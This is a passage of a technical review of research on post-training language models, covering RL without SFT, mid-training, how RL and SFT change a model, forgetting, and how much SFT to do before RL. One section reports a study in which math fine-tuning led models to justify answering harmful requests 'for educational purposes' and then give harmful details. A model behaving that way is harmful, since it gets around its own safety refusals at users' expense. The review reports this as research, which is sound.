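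The effect was erratic. Four of the eight runs at that checkpoint produced most of the gain. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. Still, the effect appeared on fresh problems, so memorized test answers can't fully explain it.

The quality of the model's attempts cannot explain the difference either. In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues trained a checkpoint from the end of pretraining and one from early mid-training on the same attempts with the same random rewards. The mid-trained checkpoint gained more on average, whichever checkpoint had written the attempts, so mid-training had changed how the model responded to RL.

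They also replaced the practice questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised the model's score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run passed 23%. The model can't have learned to solve problems from random tokens, so RL must have made it more likely to use skills it already had.

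The choice of prompts matters too. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) found that random rewards can help when the prompts cover a narrow subject in which the model is already strong. With a broad range of prompts, random rewards made the model's output more random and weakened its abilities.

The most encouraging result for zero RL comes from Mao and colleagues, who tested a checkpoint from the end of pretraining. It had trained mostly on web text and had not yet been through mid-training, but RL with correct rewards still raised its score by almost 80 points, though only on grade-school arithmetic. Their results also show that a starting score is a poor predictor of how a model will respond to RL. Two OLMo 2 checkpoints both started at 3.5%, but in their best runs with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% and the other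 55%.

### A controlled test of pretraining, mid-training and RL

Researchers can't control what most base models learned before RL. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by training models from scratch on text they had generated.

Each of their problems began as a network of quantities, such as the numbers of lions and elephants in a zoo, connected by arithmetic operations. The number of operations set the difficulty. A template then turned the network into a story about a zoo, a school or a film festival. The models had 100 million parameters and were pretrained on 10 billion tokens of problems with worked solutions. An answer counted as correct only if every step and the final result were right.

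In the main experiment, the team pretrained a model on problems of 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts, the model could sometimes solve problems of 11 to 14 operations, but almost never those of 15 to 20. The team then applied GRPO with about 200,000 problems from different ranges.

RL extended what the model could do only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice problems were slightly harder than those the model could solve reliably. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42 points, while problems with 17 to 20 operations were too hard for the model to learn much from. This may explain some of the disagreement over whether RL adds new abilities, since many studies test models on material that was well covered in pretraining.

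The team also varied the share of the harder problems in the pretraining data. RL helped most when that share was about a fifth, raising pass@128 on problems of 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. With a larger share, the base model started out better and RL added less. A small gain from RL can therefore mean that the model had already learned the skill in pretraining.

#### How much exposure is enough?

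Another experiment tested whether RL could help a model apply a skill in a setting it had rarely seen. Pretraining included zoo problems of every difficulty but only the simplest school problems, with two operations each. RL then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems, with up to 20 operations.

When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to teach the model to solve complex ones. At 1%, RL succeeded even on problems that took 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. The model had seen the basic pieces in the school setting and had learned from the zoo problems how to combine them.

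One percent of the data is about 100 million tokens here, but this threshold isn't universal. It depends on which school problems the model sees in pretraining, as well as how often it sees them. When those problems covered the full range of difficulty, 0.1% was enough for skills to transfer, even if RL included no school problems.

#### Adding mid-training before RL

In the mid-training experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept training the model with the pretraining objective on worked solutions, most of them with 11 to 14 operations. They then applied RL to problems from the same range. To compare mid-training and RL fairly, they converted RL's computation into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens. Each RL problem, with six attempts, took about as much computation as 20,000 tokens of mid-training.

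With the same total budget, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hard problems of 15 to 20 operations. Spending 80% of the budget on mid-training worked best for single attempts at problems of 11 to 14 operations. For the hardest problems, spending 80% on RL worked better, with mid-training used only as preparation.

With budgets of 8.4 billion token equivalents or more, RL alone achieved the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems, although a combination of mid-training and RL was still better for single attempts. So part of the benefit of mid-training is that it saves computation, and a developer with enough computation may be able to get similar results through RL alone.

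Even in the version with RL alone, the model had already trained on 10 billion tokens of worked solutions in exactly the format it needed, which is why Zhang and colleagues did not add a separate SFT stage. Their study shows what RL can build on earlier imitation, but it can't show what RL would do for a model that had never seen a worked solution.

The same issue affects zero RL on commercial base models. If a developer moves reasoning traces from SFT to mid-training, the RL that follows is called "zero RL" even though the model has already imitated the same examples. Zhang and colleagues think mid-training explains much of the difference between Qwen and Llama. They cite *OctoThinker* (2025), in which Llama models reached RL performance comparable to Qwen's after mid-training on structured reasoning data.

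### What eight wrong sums can teach

If a base model already has the skills it needs, a supervised stage may only have to teach it how to lay out an answer. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, tested an extreme version of this idea using OLMo-2-1B, a base model with about 1 billion parameters, and grade-school math problems from GSM8K.

In one study, researchers inserted realistic mistakes into GSM8K's worked solutions, such as a wrong operation or a missing step. They made 360 versions of the data, varying the type, position and number of mistakes. They fine-tuned a model on each version and then applied GRPO with correct rewards. With SFT alone, average accuracy fell from 43.6% with clean solutions to 13.8% when every example was corrupted. After RL, the average was about 60% at every level of corruption.

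The team then removed almost all of the reasoning, writing three-line examples that contained only a simple addition in the required layout. In the corrupted version, even the sum was wrong, and one example gave 655 + 115 as 26. Eight such examples were enough to change the result of RL.

| Supervised stage before RL | Accuracy on GSM8K after RL |
|---|---|
| None | 35.00% |
| Full set of correct GSM8K solutions | 60.71% |
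| Eight correct sums | 60.93% |
| Eight wrong sums | 69.30% |

The model learned from the eight wrong sums to write some working and then give a final answer in the expected place. It can't have learned arithmetic from them, and the rest of the improvement came from RL. With the team's settings, SFT on eight examples requires only eight updates to the model, and the runs on these simple sums took about 7 to 26 seconds of GPU time.

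The 34-point gap overstates the improvement in reasoning. The scores are pass@2, and the scoring program accepted only answers in an exact format. The model without SFT wrote poorly formatted traces, so some of its failures may have been correct answers in the wrong format. With 32 attempts per problem, RL alone reached 80.1%, and the other methods were less than 10 points ahead. The model without SFT could solve most of the problems, but much less reliably than the others.

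The advantage of more than 8 points for wrong sums over right ones is also suspicious. I see no obvious reason why false arithmetic would prepare a model better, so the gap is probably due to chance variation between runs. It is safer to conclude that correctness made little difference. That conclusion is based on one small model and easy problems, and Misra and colleagues leave larger models and harder tasks to future work.

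Gandhi and colleagues also found that wrong solutions could prepare a model for RL, but the useful form differed between the two studies. A model can usually work straight through a GSM8K problem to the answer, so it may need to learn only the layout. Countdown requires a search, and the model needed examples of checking and backtracking. In both cases, RL then taught the model to get the content right, building on what the base model had already learned.

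This also helps explain why SFT harmed Mistral-Small-24B. That model trained for at least 100 steps on complete short solutions, so it learned a way of solving problems as well as a layout. Misra and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their results, where the full set of correct solutions did worse than most of the sets of simple sums.

### Which base models can do without SFT?

RL can produce strong reasoning without SFT in post-training, but how well it works depends mainly on the base model.

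Zero RL works well on base models that have already trained on a lot of worked reasoning. Qwen2.5 is the clearest example, since Zeng and colleagues attribute its early reasoning habits to extensive synthetic data in pretraining. DeepSeek's V3-Base is probably another. These models got their supervised teaching during pretraining, so "RL alone" describes only their post-training.

A capable base model that rarely checks its work can also improve a great deal, as Mistral-Small-24B did. Such a model needs training problems it can sometimes solve and a reward that doesn't penalize correct answers for their format.

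Small base models with few reasoning habits, such as Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, gain much less from RL. It can make them better at easy problems, but they tend to stop improving early or collapse on hard ones. A little SFT, or more pretraining on the right kind of text, can considerably increase these gains.

When a base model almost never produces the required behavior, zero RL with an all-or-nothing reward fails. In one experiment, Clay and colleagues trained models to produce a particular movie quote. Qwen2-7B, which started with a success rate of about 3.5%, eventually learned it, while Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never did. Giving partial credit can solve this problem, but developers often use a cold start instead. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied RL directly to a base model for math, which it could already do to some extent. With the same base model,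 they used SFT first for tasks that involved calling software tools, because the model had not learned the format.

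## What does each stage change in the model?

A model trained only with SFT and a model trained only with RL can reach the same score, as DeepSeek's Dev3 and R1-Zero did on AIME 2024. They may still differ in the range of solutions they produce, how well they handle unfamiliar tasks and how much earlier ability they keep. Many of these differences come from the training text, since SFT normally uses answers from another source and RL uses the model's own.

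### Copying answers and reweighting them

A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the next token of a demonstration has probability $p$, the slope of the loss makes a step of SFT push that token's score up in proportion to $1-p$. A token with a probability of 1% therefore gets about ten times the push of one with 90% (0.99 versus 0.10), so SFT has the strongest effect on the demonstration tokens that the model was least likely to write.

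RL can reinforce only what the model writes itself, so it mostly shifts probability among answers that the model already gives fairly often.

Researchers describe this difference with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{y}P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Each possible answer $y$ counts in proportion to how often $P$ gives it, so swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the result. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the order determines which distribution the samples come from.

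SFT minimizes the forward KL divergence, KL(demonstration source ‖ model), which is large when the demonstrations contain something the model rarely writes. The model therefore has to cover all of the demonstrations. RL minimizes the reverse KL divergence, KL(model ‖ target distribution), which is large when the model gives answers that are rare in the target. Leaving out some of the target's good answers increases it only slightly.

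For RL with a penalty on drifting from the starting model, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, give the target as

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, every correct answer's probability grows by the same factor. Any answer with zero probability under the starting model stays at zero in the target.

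Suppose a model has three methods for solving a problem. Method A always gives a wrong answer, B and C always give the right one, and all the demonstrations use C. The table shows where each kind of training would end in an ideal case, with a very weak penalty in RL.

| Method | Answer | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrong | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| B | Right | 36% | 0% | 90% |
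| C | Right | 4% | 100% | 10% |

Both trained models are always right, but SFT has removed B even though it worked, while RL has kept the original 9-to-1 ratio between B and C. With the trained model as $P$ and the starting model as $Q$, the KL divergence is 0.92 after RL and 3.22 after SFT, so RL has changed the model much less. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves a general version of this. Under simplifying assumptions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges on the model closest to the starting one among those that always earn the reward.

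In practice, RL tends to narrow the model's choices further. At first the model tries B nine times as often as C, so training reinforces B more often, and about 72% of groups of 8 attempts contain no C. C can almost disappear over many steps.

### Does RL add new abilities?

If RL only reweights existing answers, the starting model should solve the same problems given enough attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by measuring pass@k before and after RL. Most of the models tested had been released by other teams, including several from Zeng and colleagues' zero-RL experiments.

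With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models did better in math, coding and visual reasoning than the base models they started from. The base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva math benchmark, a 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RL-trained version.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The team read the traces for the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved, and found at least one sound trace for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the RL-trained model's 25. Coding tests, which are very hard to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern.

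By contrast, a 7B model distilled from R1 kept a much higher pass@k than its base model as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add new reasoning patterns, while current RL methods only make existing ones more reliable.

Liu, Diao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about RL in *ProRL* (2025). They ran RL for longer and argued that this expanded the range of problems the model could solve. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compared their model with the starting model on puzzles such as graph coloring, in which connected points of a network must have different colors. On a hard version of graph coloring, the starting model solved 12% of the puzzles with one attempt and needed 2,048 attempts to solve them all. The ProRL model solved 96% with one attempt and all of them with two.

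That isn't a new ability by the pass@k test, because the starting model could already solve every puzzle given enough attempts, though few people would make 2,048. On graphs with 20 points, the starting model solved no puzzles with one or two attempts, while the ProRL model solved 88% with one and 98% with two. *The Invisible Leash* also found tasks on which the ProRL model covered fewer problems than the starting model.

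The choice of problems probably explains part of the disagreement. Zeng and colleagues' models were trained on a familiar kind of math problem, which left little room for new abilities. Some of ProRL's clearest gains came on puzzles that the starting model almost always failed. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that RL extends what a model can do when the training problems are slightly too hard for it.

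ProRL also started from a model distilled from R1, so its RL followed a large supervised stage. This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues saw the usual reversal in DeepCoder-14B, which also had RL after distillation from R1.

#### Gains hidden by losses

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* how a model can gain abilities while its overall pass@k falls. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 8 attempts per problem. If 1 of the 8 is correct, the estimated success rate is 12.5%, and at that rate 256 attempts are almost certain to include a correct one. More practice on the problem can't raise pass@256 much, but it keeps narrowing the range of solutions the model produces, which can leave it unable to solve other problems.

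Over most of the long training run, from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

The team also tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of them during ordinary RL, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number that it could solve before. This isn't conclusive on its own, because a model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time.

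A second experiment gives stronger evidence. The team trained the model only on problems where all 8 attempts were wrong, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. There were no correct answers to reinforce, so the training worked entirely by making wrong answers less likely. Standard GRPO can't do this when every attempt fails.

The team then designed a method called Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), which gives more weight to problems with few or no successes.

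| Test | Model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Base model | 64.5% | 90.8% | 96.2% |
| MATH-500 | GRPO | 77.5% | 88.3% | 93.0% |
| MATH-500 | BBG | 75.6% | 91.6% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2025 | Base model | 7.4% | 26.4% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2025 | GRPO | 10.8% | 26.3% | 46.7% |
| AIME 2025 | BBG | 9.9% | 32.0% | 63.3% |

BBG kept most of GRPO's improvement on single attempts without GRPO's decline at 256 attempts. On AIME, though, its 10-point lead over the base model is only three problems.

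#### Where the dispute stands in 2026

It is now well established that ordinary RL often lowers pass@k at large k. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that gains in pass@1 always come with this loss. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) notes that the loss matters most for systems that make many attempts and pick the best. It recommends that researchers report not only a model's final score but also which problems it could solve before RL but not after.

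Researchers still disagree about how far better methods can avoid the loss. *BroRL* (2025) proposes making many more attempts per problem, which in a simulation stopped correct answers from losing probability. But Yue and colleagues saw only a slight improvement when they increased the attempts from 8 to 32. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for a planned sequence of problems. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) favors the skeptics, as it found that RL improved the model's output without changing how the model internally represented arithmetic errors.

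The results suggest that the usual decline is a side effect of ordinary RL and doesn't prove that RL can't teach anything new. New abilities seem most likely to appear when the problems are hard enough that the model has something new to learn, but it still gets a useful training signal. The experiments that measured this used models of up to 32 billion parameters, so the results could differ for the largest models.

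### How the range of solutions changes

Pass@k counts correct answers but doesn't show how many different ways a model reaches them. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2025) compares these ways in twelve public models, four at each of three sizes (1.5B, 7B and 14B): a base model, an RL model, an SFT model and a model trained with SFT and then RL. Each model wrote 256 solutions to every problem in three sets of competition math, and the researchers grouped solutions with similar wording.

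RL sharply reduced the number of distinct wrong solutions, but it also reduced the number of distinct correct ones. SFT added correct solutions but left many of the wrong ones in place. This plausibly explains why SFT usually comes before RL, since it can add correct solutions before RL removes wrong ones.

The team also sorted the sentences in the solutions into 2,000 clusters, each standing for a type of reasoning step. A few types were very common and the rest were increasingly rare. RL made this drop in frequency about 2.5 times as steep, so the model relied more heavily on a few types of step. SFT made it about a third as steep, which spread the reasoning over many more types.

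These results fit the three-method example for RL. For SFT, they show what happens when the demonstrations contain many methods instead of one. But the models came from different developers, and Matsutani and colleagues did not control for differences in training data. The main SFT models had learned from R1, so some of the expansion may be due to R1 being a strong teacher. Grouping by wording is also imperfect, because the same method can be described in different words.

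### Does SFT only memorize?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) compared SFT and RL on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task. The researchers trained models under one set of rules and tested them under another. In the card game, for example, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. What models learned through RL carried over to the new rules, while SFT tended to fit them to the old ones.

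*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this result depends on the conditions. It notes that Chu and colleagues trained without long reasoning traces, and that other studies stopped training early, used weak models or used uneven data.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 math problems with long reasoning traces written by Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, math scores had improved a lot, but scores for following instructions and answering general requests had fallen. After eight passes, the model beat its starting scores in math, coding, science and instruction following. Several scores had dipped and then recovered, so a researcher who stopped during the dip would have concluded that SFT doesn't generalize.

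Answer length rose sharply early in training, when scores were often lowest, and fell as scores recovered. The model seems to have learned to write long answers before it learned to reason well.

Extra training steps were not the only reason for the recovery. With updates fixed at 640, training for eight passes through 2,500 examples gave a score of 61.7% on AIME 2024, while one pass through 20,000 examples gave 48.0%.

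The choice of data mattered even more. The table gives Qwen3-14B's scores after eight passes through about 20,000 examples of each kind.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Math with long traces | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Same math without the traces | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
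| Same problems with human solutions of mixed quality | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown puzzles with long traces | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

Training on traces from the Countdown puzzle raised the model's scores in competition math and coding, even though the puzzle involves no algebra, geometry or programming. This suggests that the model learned general habits such as checking and backtracking. By contrast, the mixed-quality solutions lowered all four scores, though they covered the same problems as the much better long traces.

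Stronger models also gained more from the same data. The 14B model improved broadly, but a 1.7B model gained little or got worse, even in math, and kept writing very long answers. Ren and colleagues suggest the smaller model had copied what reasoning looks like without learning how to use it.

They also compared SFT with GRPO on the same base model and problems, with the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks. This shows that SFT doesn't inevitably lead to memorization. It doesn't settle which method generalizes better, because the total computation differed and SFT had the benefit of a 32B teacher.

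### What does the model forget?

A model can learn a general skill from new data and still lose old ones. In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of the 7B instruction-tuned OLMo 2 on 91,000 school-level math questions, one with GRPO and the other with SFT on R1's traces. GRPO modestly improved the model's score on MATH-500 and slightly lowered its scores on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. SFT produced larger gains and larger losses.

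The team saved 20 checkpoints from each run and measured their KL divergence from the original model. The divergence rose quickly under SFT and leveled off at a high value, while under GRPO it rose slowly and stayed much lower. Both methods most changed the parts of the network that control which earlier tokens the model attends to. SFT also changed the middle layers more than GRPO did, and earlier research had located factual knowledge there. But when the team froze parts of those layers during SFT, the GPQA Diamond score improved and most other scores did not, so it is unclear whether those changes caused the forgetting.

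Another weakness of the comparison is that SFT needed a learning rate about 50 times as high as GRPO's, and a higher learning rate changes a model more, whatever the training method. The model had also already been trained with RL.

Shenfeld and colleagues reduced the first problem by training dozens of models with different settings and comparing the best results for each method. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, science questions or tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. RL left the older abilities almost unchanged as the new skill improved, while SFT weakened them, most sharply in the math experiment.

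#### Distance from the original model

The best predictor of forgetting in their experiments was the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small test with images of handwritten digits and 71% in the language models. Changes in the weights predicted forgetting much less well.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested this idea directly on the digit task, where the network had to tell odd digits from even ones and any label of the right parity counted as correct. They worked out which correct labels would change the network least and used those for SFT. The network then forgot less than it did with RL. So RL's advantage seems to come from staying close to the original model, and SFT can have the same advantage with suitable data.

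RL keeps the model close to its starting point because it trains on the model's own attempts. On the science questions, a version of RL that reinforced correct answers and ignored wrong ones preserved old skills about as well as GRPO. A method that trained on both good and bad examples written by other models caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Whether the model wrote the training text itself mattered more than whether training punished mistakes.

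Chen, Razin and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models. The table shows the point change on the training task and the average change on other tasks, including math and safety tests. Their SFT data came from a 70B Llama model.

| Model | Training task | SFT: new task | SFT: other tasks | GRPO: new task | GRPO: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
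| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | IFEval | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Countdown | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

In a simple simulation where the model had separate peaks for old and new skills, reverse KL moved the new peak and left the old one nearly intact, while forward KL took probability away from the old peak. When the model was a single bell curve, reverse KL forgot slightly more than forward KL. RL might be expected to abandon old skills in this way because reverse KL favors a few good answers. But Chen, Razin and colleagues think the model with separate peaks is closer to a real language model.

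Removing GRPO's penalty on drift made little difference in most experiments, which again suggests that RL limits forgetting mainly because the model trains on its own text. SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused a lot of forgetting. When the team had the model write new answers before each pass through the data, SFT caused little or no forgetting and matched or exceeded the usual SFT score on the new task. Developers may therefore be able to get much of RL's protection against forgetting without generating new attempts at every step.

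The two teams disagree about how far KL divergence explains forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues report that the link did not always hold in their experiments. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a large shift on a new task should damage unrelated skills, or whether the pattern holds in the largest models.

#### Loss of safety behavior

Ren and colleagues found that math training with long traces also weakened refusals. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, the original models often refused at once. After SFT, the models typically began with warnings, then justified answering "for educational purposes" and gave harmful details. A search detected such self-justification in 67.3% of the fine-tuned Qwen3-14B's responses, compared with 6.3% for the base model.

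The long traces mattered more than the math itself. Training on the same problems and final solutions without the long traces led to self-justification in 31.0% of responses and a much smaller decline in safety. Ren and colleagues suggest that the traces teach the model to keep looking for ways around obstacles, including its own refusals. If so, the loss of safety is partly unwanted generalization, and preserving old skills may not be enough to prevent it.

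## How should the supervised stage be done if reinforcement learning will follow?

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, found that the checkpoint with the best test scores after SFT is often not the one that does best after RL. Some companies give the two stages to separate teams, so the SFT team tends to hand over the checkpoint with the best scores.

### When a better SFT score misleads

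Kang and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, which took more than a million GPU hours. They used math traces from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B for SFT, then ran GRPO on math problems and averaged the scores over seven math benchmarks.

Repeating examples during SFT could raise a model's score before RL without improving its score afterward. The SFT score of Mistral-NeMo-12B kept rising through four passes over the data, but its score after RL stopped improving beyond two. Before RL, a Llama 3 8B model trained on varied, unrepeated examples was 5% behind one trained on repeated examples, but after RL it was about 6% ahead. Some repetition still helped, since in most experiments two passes over half the examples beat one pass over all of them, both before and after RL.

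Models also learned faster from the shortest traces, which were closest to what they already wrote, but they ended up well behind models trained on a random selection of traces.

Qwen3-4B-Base was a more extreme case. SFT raised its score a lot before RL, but after RL most versions were no better than the base model without SFT, and some were worse. The exceptions were the versions trained on the longest traces and on a mix of the longest and shortest. Qwen3 may have already learned much of this reasoning in pretraining, which would leave little for SFT to add.

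In one set of Llama models, the SFT score explained only 43% of the variation in final scores. Kang and colleagues propose two better predictors, pass@64 and the loss on traces held out from SFT. This loss starts to rise when a model memorizes its training examples.

The table shows how well each measure predicted the models' ranking after RL. A value of 1 would mean a perfect prediction.

| What varied in SFT | Model | SFT score (pass@1) | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
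|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | Not used | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | Not used | 0.98 |

The team didn't use held-out loss to compare selections of examples, because a model does better on held-out traces that resemble its own training data. Although the project involved hundreds of models, each of these correlations comes from only 10 to 17 SFT checkpoints. Measuring Pass@64 also takes a lot of compute, but much less than RL runs that took up to five days each.

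Pass@64 probably works because it reflects how a model's successes are spread across problems. Suppose Model A has a 50% chance of solving each problem, while Model B has a 98% chance on half of the problems and a 2% chance on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but pass@64 is almost 100% for A and about 86% for B. GRPO learns only from groups of attempts that contain both right and wrong answers. With 8 attempts per group, about 99% of A's groups are mixed, compared with 15% of B's, so A produces more than six times as many usable groups.

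### How too much SFT weakens RL

Prolonged SFT can push a model toward Model B's pattern. Each pass over the training data shifts probability from the alternatives to the demonstrated tokens, so entropy falls and the model's attempts at a problem become more alike.

In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case. They fine-tuned EvoLM-4B, a small model whose pretraining data did not include the test problems, for either 2 or 32 passes over a set of math examples, then applied the same RL to both versions.

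| Measure | 2 passes | 32 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the training examples | 0.111 | 0.002 |
| Entropy | 0.184 | 0.024 |
| MATH-500, one attempt | 15.2% | 15.8% |
| MATH-500, several attempts | 30.5% | 27.0% |
| Average over math and other tests, before RL | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| Average over math and other tests, after RL | 17.0% | 14.9% |

A loss of 0.002 means the model gave a typical demonstrated token a probability of about 99.8%, so it had nearly memorized the examples. It scored slightly higher on single attempts, but it solved fewer problems when given several attempts and gained less from RL.

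Liu, Liu and colleagues describe this as a loss of plasticity, the capacity to keep learning. During RL, the over-trained model had larger gradients (the corrections that training calculates for the weights), but its weights changed less and its scores improved less. The researchers think long SFT had moved the model into a "sharp" region, where small changes to the weights have large effects on the loss, which makes further training difficult. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the effect of low entropy, because the over-trained model had both problems.

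*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* reports a similar reversal in a series of Qwen checkpoints. As SFT continued, the best pass@10 reached during RL fell from 81% to 48%. Checkpoints with higher pass@1 before RL tended to finish lower, and those with higher entropy tended to finish higher. A series of DeepSeek checkpoints did not show this reversal. They all improved with RL, and the differences between them shrank.

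The study explains the contrast with a threshold of 0.083 for groups of 8 attempts, which matches the success rate at which half of all groups would contain at least one correct answer. The DeepSeek checkpoints stayed above four times the threshold, while the later Qwen checkpoints fell below it. The study suggests checking entropy before RL and again after 150 of 400 steps, so that a developer can abandon a bad starting point early.

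#### Repairing an over-trained model

Liu, Liu and colleagues also tried to repair the over-trained model before RL. Their method, Rejuvenation, first averages its weights with those of the base model:

$$\theta_{\text{fused}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{SFT}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{SFT}}$ and $\theta_{\text{base}}$ are the weights after and before SFT, and $\alpha$ is the share of the SFT change to keep. On average, $\alpha = 0.5$ worked best. The method then finds the tokens on which SFT changed the model's entropy most, identifies the neurons that contributed most to the model's confidence, and resets those neurons to their values in the base model.

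Before RL, the repair lowered the model's average score from 10.0% to 5.4%. After RL, the repaired model reached 17.5%, compared with 14.9% without the repair and 17.0% for the model that had only 2 passes of SFT. Averaging the weights alone also reached 17.0%, so the more complicated neuron reset added only half a percentage point. On the math tests, the repaired model still scored slightly below the 2-pass model.

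The results were mixed on a test of customer service agents that used the larger Qwen3-8B. On retail tasks, the repair raised the final score from 70.3% to 77.0%, close to the 78.3% of a moderately trained model. On airline tasks, the over-trained model did best without the repair.

Rejuvenation is useful if a developer already has an over-trained checkpoint and the base model's weights. Stopping SFT earlier gives nearly the same result with less work.

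### How much SFT is enough?

Some research favors much more SFT. In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-Training*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on sets of 1,000, 102,000 and 889,000 math traces from DeepSeek models, and started RL at different points in SFT. They fitted a curve to the RL scores from each starting point to estimate a ceiling, the score that RL would approach with unlimited computation.

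It was usually best to switch to RL when the loss on held-out traces was within 2% of its lowest value. With the largest dataset, switching early gave an estimated ceiling of 81.1%. Waiting until the loss had leveled off raised it to 85.7% but took 15 times as much SFT computation. For small or easy datasets, it was sometimes best to switch a little later, when the loss had risen by 2% to 10%. Past that, the ceiling could fall quickly.

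With 1,000 traces, the model reached about 74% using a small fraction of the computation that the larger sets needed, but then stopped improving. The largest set gave a better score than this after SFT and left more room for RL to improve the model. Among the sets of 102,000 traces, the one with the hardest problems gave the best results.

The ceilings are extrapolations, so the team's measured scores with Llama 3.2 3B are a useful check. The base model scored 2.3%, and RL alone did not improve it.

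| SFT data | After SFT | After SFT and RL | Gain from RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 traces | 24.0% | 24.9% | 0.9 |
| 102,000 traces, easy problems | 52.0% | 53.7% | 1.7 |
| 102,000 traces, mixed problems | 53.2% | 55.1% | 1.9 |
| 102,000 traces, hard problems | 55.3% | 56.3% | 1.0 |
| 889,000 traces | 67.1% | 70.1% | 3.0 |

More data clearly produced a better final model, but nearly all the advantage came from SFT. RL lasted at most 200 steps here, and a longer run might have narrowed the differences.

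#### Do the studies really disagree?

Ding and colleagues advise continuing SFT until it brings little further improvement, while research on over-training seems to support stopping early. Comparing the conditions behind each recommendation makes them easier to reconcile.

| Study | Models | SFT data | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.2 3B | 1,000 to 889,000 traces from DeepSeek models | Use a lot of data and stop near the lowest held-out loss |
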